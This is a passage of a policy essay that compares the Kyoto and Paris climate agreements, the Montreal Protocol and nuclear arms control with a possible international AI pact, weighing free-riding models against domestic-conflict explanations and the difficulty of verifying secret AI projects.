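The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emission limits for industrialised countries, averaging about 5 percent below earlier levels for the years 2008 to 2012. The cuts were modest and their coverage was limited. Developing countries had no limits, and Russia's limit was so high that it had spare permits. The United States never ratified the treaty. According to estimates cited by Sunstein, it would have lost by complying even if every other party had complied. That puts R below P, so the treaty was a deadlock for the United States, and no amount of enforcement would have made it attractive.

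Members could also escape their obligations. By 2005, Canada was about 30 percent above its target, and in 2011 it announced that it would leave. Kyoto's penalty required a country that emitted 100 tonnes too much to cut 130 extra tonnes in the next period. Barrett calls this penalty a "phantom" because the country could demand a looser limit for that period before agreeing to one.

The Paris Agreement of 2015 replaced negotiated limits with targets that each government announces for itself, and the other governments review its progress. Nearly every country joined, as the model predicts for a treaty that requires little. Barrett (2016) complained in lecture slides that negotiators kept treating the climate as a prisoner's dilemma and then relying on voluntary contributions. He thought they should look for agreements that need only coordination, which the international system handles well.

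An AI pact can instead be narrow and deep if the danger comes mainly from two countries' most advanced systems. In Barrett's example, a treaty between two countries is stable because either one's departure ends it, and each country's payoff is 800 inside the treaty and 600 without it. WAICO, with 29 founders and no announced limit on any country's models, is closer to the broad and shallow kind and would do little about the danger from those systems.

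In Barrett's model, however, every country can see who has left. He argues that a treaty able to deter leaving will also deter cheating, since the worst a cheat can do is behave like an outsider, but this holds only if the other members notice the cheating. In the two-country treaty, a member that secretly cut 40 units instead of 80 would get 1,000 until its partner found out. A secret AI project is harder to detect than national emissions, which are fairly easy to estimate from fuel use, and the partner might have little time to respond.

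#### Free riding or a fight at home?

Free-riding between countries may be the wrong model for climate policy. Aklin and Mildenberger (2020) reviewed statistics, archives and interviews with elites in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, and found the evidence weak for such an influential model. They argue that climate policy mostly reflects conflict within countries over who gains and who loses. A coal company and its workers will fight a carbon tax whatever China does, and a maker of wind turbines will support it.

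Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, identify two predictions on which Aklin and Mildenberger's argument depends. If free riding were the main problem, governments should match one another's policies, and they should do little without a treaty to restrain free riders. Aklin and Mildenberger say that neither prediction holds.

This test is weaker than it looks, because a government that acts alone, regardless of what its neighbours do, fits both theories. In the FAO example, outsiders cut 40 units each, with or without a treaty and whatever anyone else does, but they are still free riding because full cooperation requires 400.

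American conduct is stronger evidence. The United States left the Paris Agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. Changes of president explain these reversals better than anything other countries did in those years. This supports Aklin and Mildenberger's account, at least for one very important country, though free riding could still limit how much even a willing president would do.

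Applied to AI, their argument is less about trust between Washington and Beijing than about the groups inside each country that would lose from restraint. Investors and chipmakers would lose money as soon as development slowed, while everyone would share the benefit of lower risk, and verification would not change that. A pact might last longer if some powerful companies profited from it, as the makers of CFC substitutes profited from the Montreal Protocol. The domestic contest is harder to see in China, where companies and officials rarely argue in public over how fast to develop AI.

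### What the comparison can bear

The table sets the cases beside a possible pact on AI.

| Feature | Nuclear arms | Ozone | Climate | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States whose consent matters most | Two | A few producers, then nearly all | Many | Two, perhaps more later |
| What outsiders can count | Launchers, and warheads with inspectors | Chemicals made and traded | Emissions, from fuel use | Chips in large data centres, but hardly algorithms |
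| Civilian value lost through restraint | Little | Little, once substitutes existed | Large | Large |
| Gain from restraint if others refuse | None or negative | Large for the United States | Small | Disputed |
| Can a secret cheat win outright? | No, while both can retaliate | No | No | Disputed |
| Penalty for leaving | A renewed arms race | Lost trade | Almost none | A renewed race, perhaps lost chips |

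AI resembles nuclear arms in having few decisive players, ozone in having a concentrated supply chain, and climate in how much the players would give up by holding back. None of the three cases matches AI in the row on cheating, which may matter most.

Harstad says that two global climate agreements are too few to learn much from, and turns to theory instead. Adding ozone and nuclear arms helps less than one might hope, because almost any of the table's six rows could explain why the Montreal Protocol on ozone did better than Kyoto. The cases also aren't independent, since Kyoto's negotiators could copy Montreal's targets and timetables.

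Scholars also assigned most of these payoffs after they knew the outcomes. Once a treaty has succeeded, it is easy to find reasons why cooperation was worthwhile. Barrett himself says that protecting the ozone layer looks easy only in hindsight, and in 1985 Europe's governments thought the Americans were panicking.

Other cases would have suggested different lessons. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention had almost universal support but no inspectors, and the Soviet Union signed it and then built the largest secret biological weapons programme in history. Like AI, biology is dual-use, easy to hide and dangerous to the people who work with it, so the convention may resemble an AI agreement more closely than the Montreal Protocol does.
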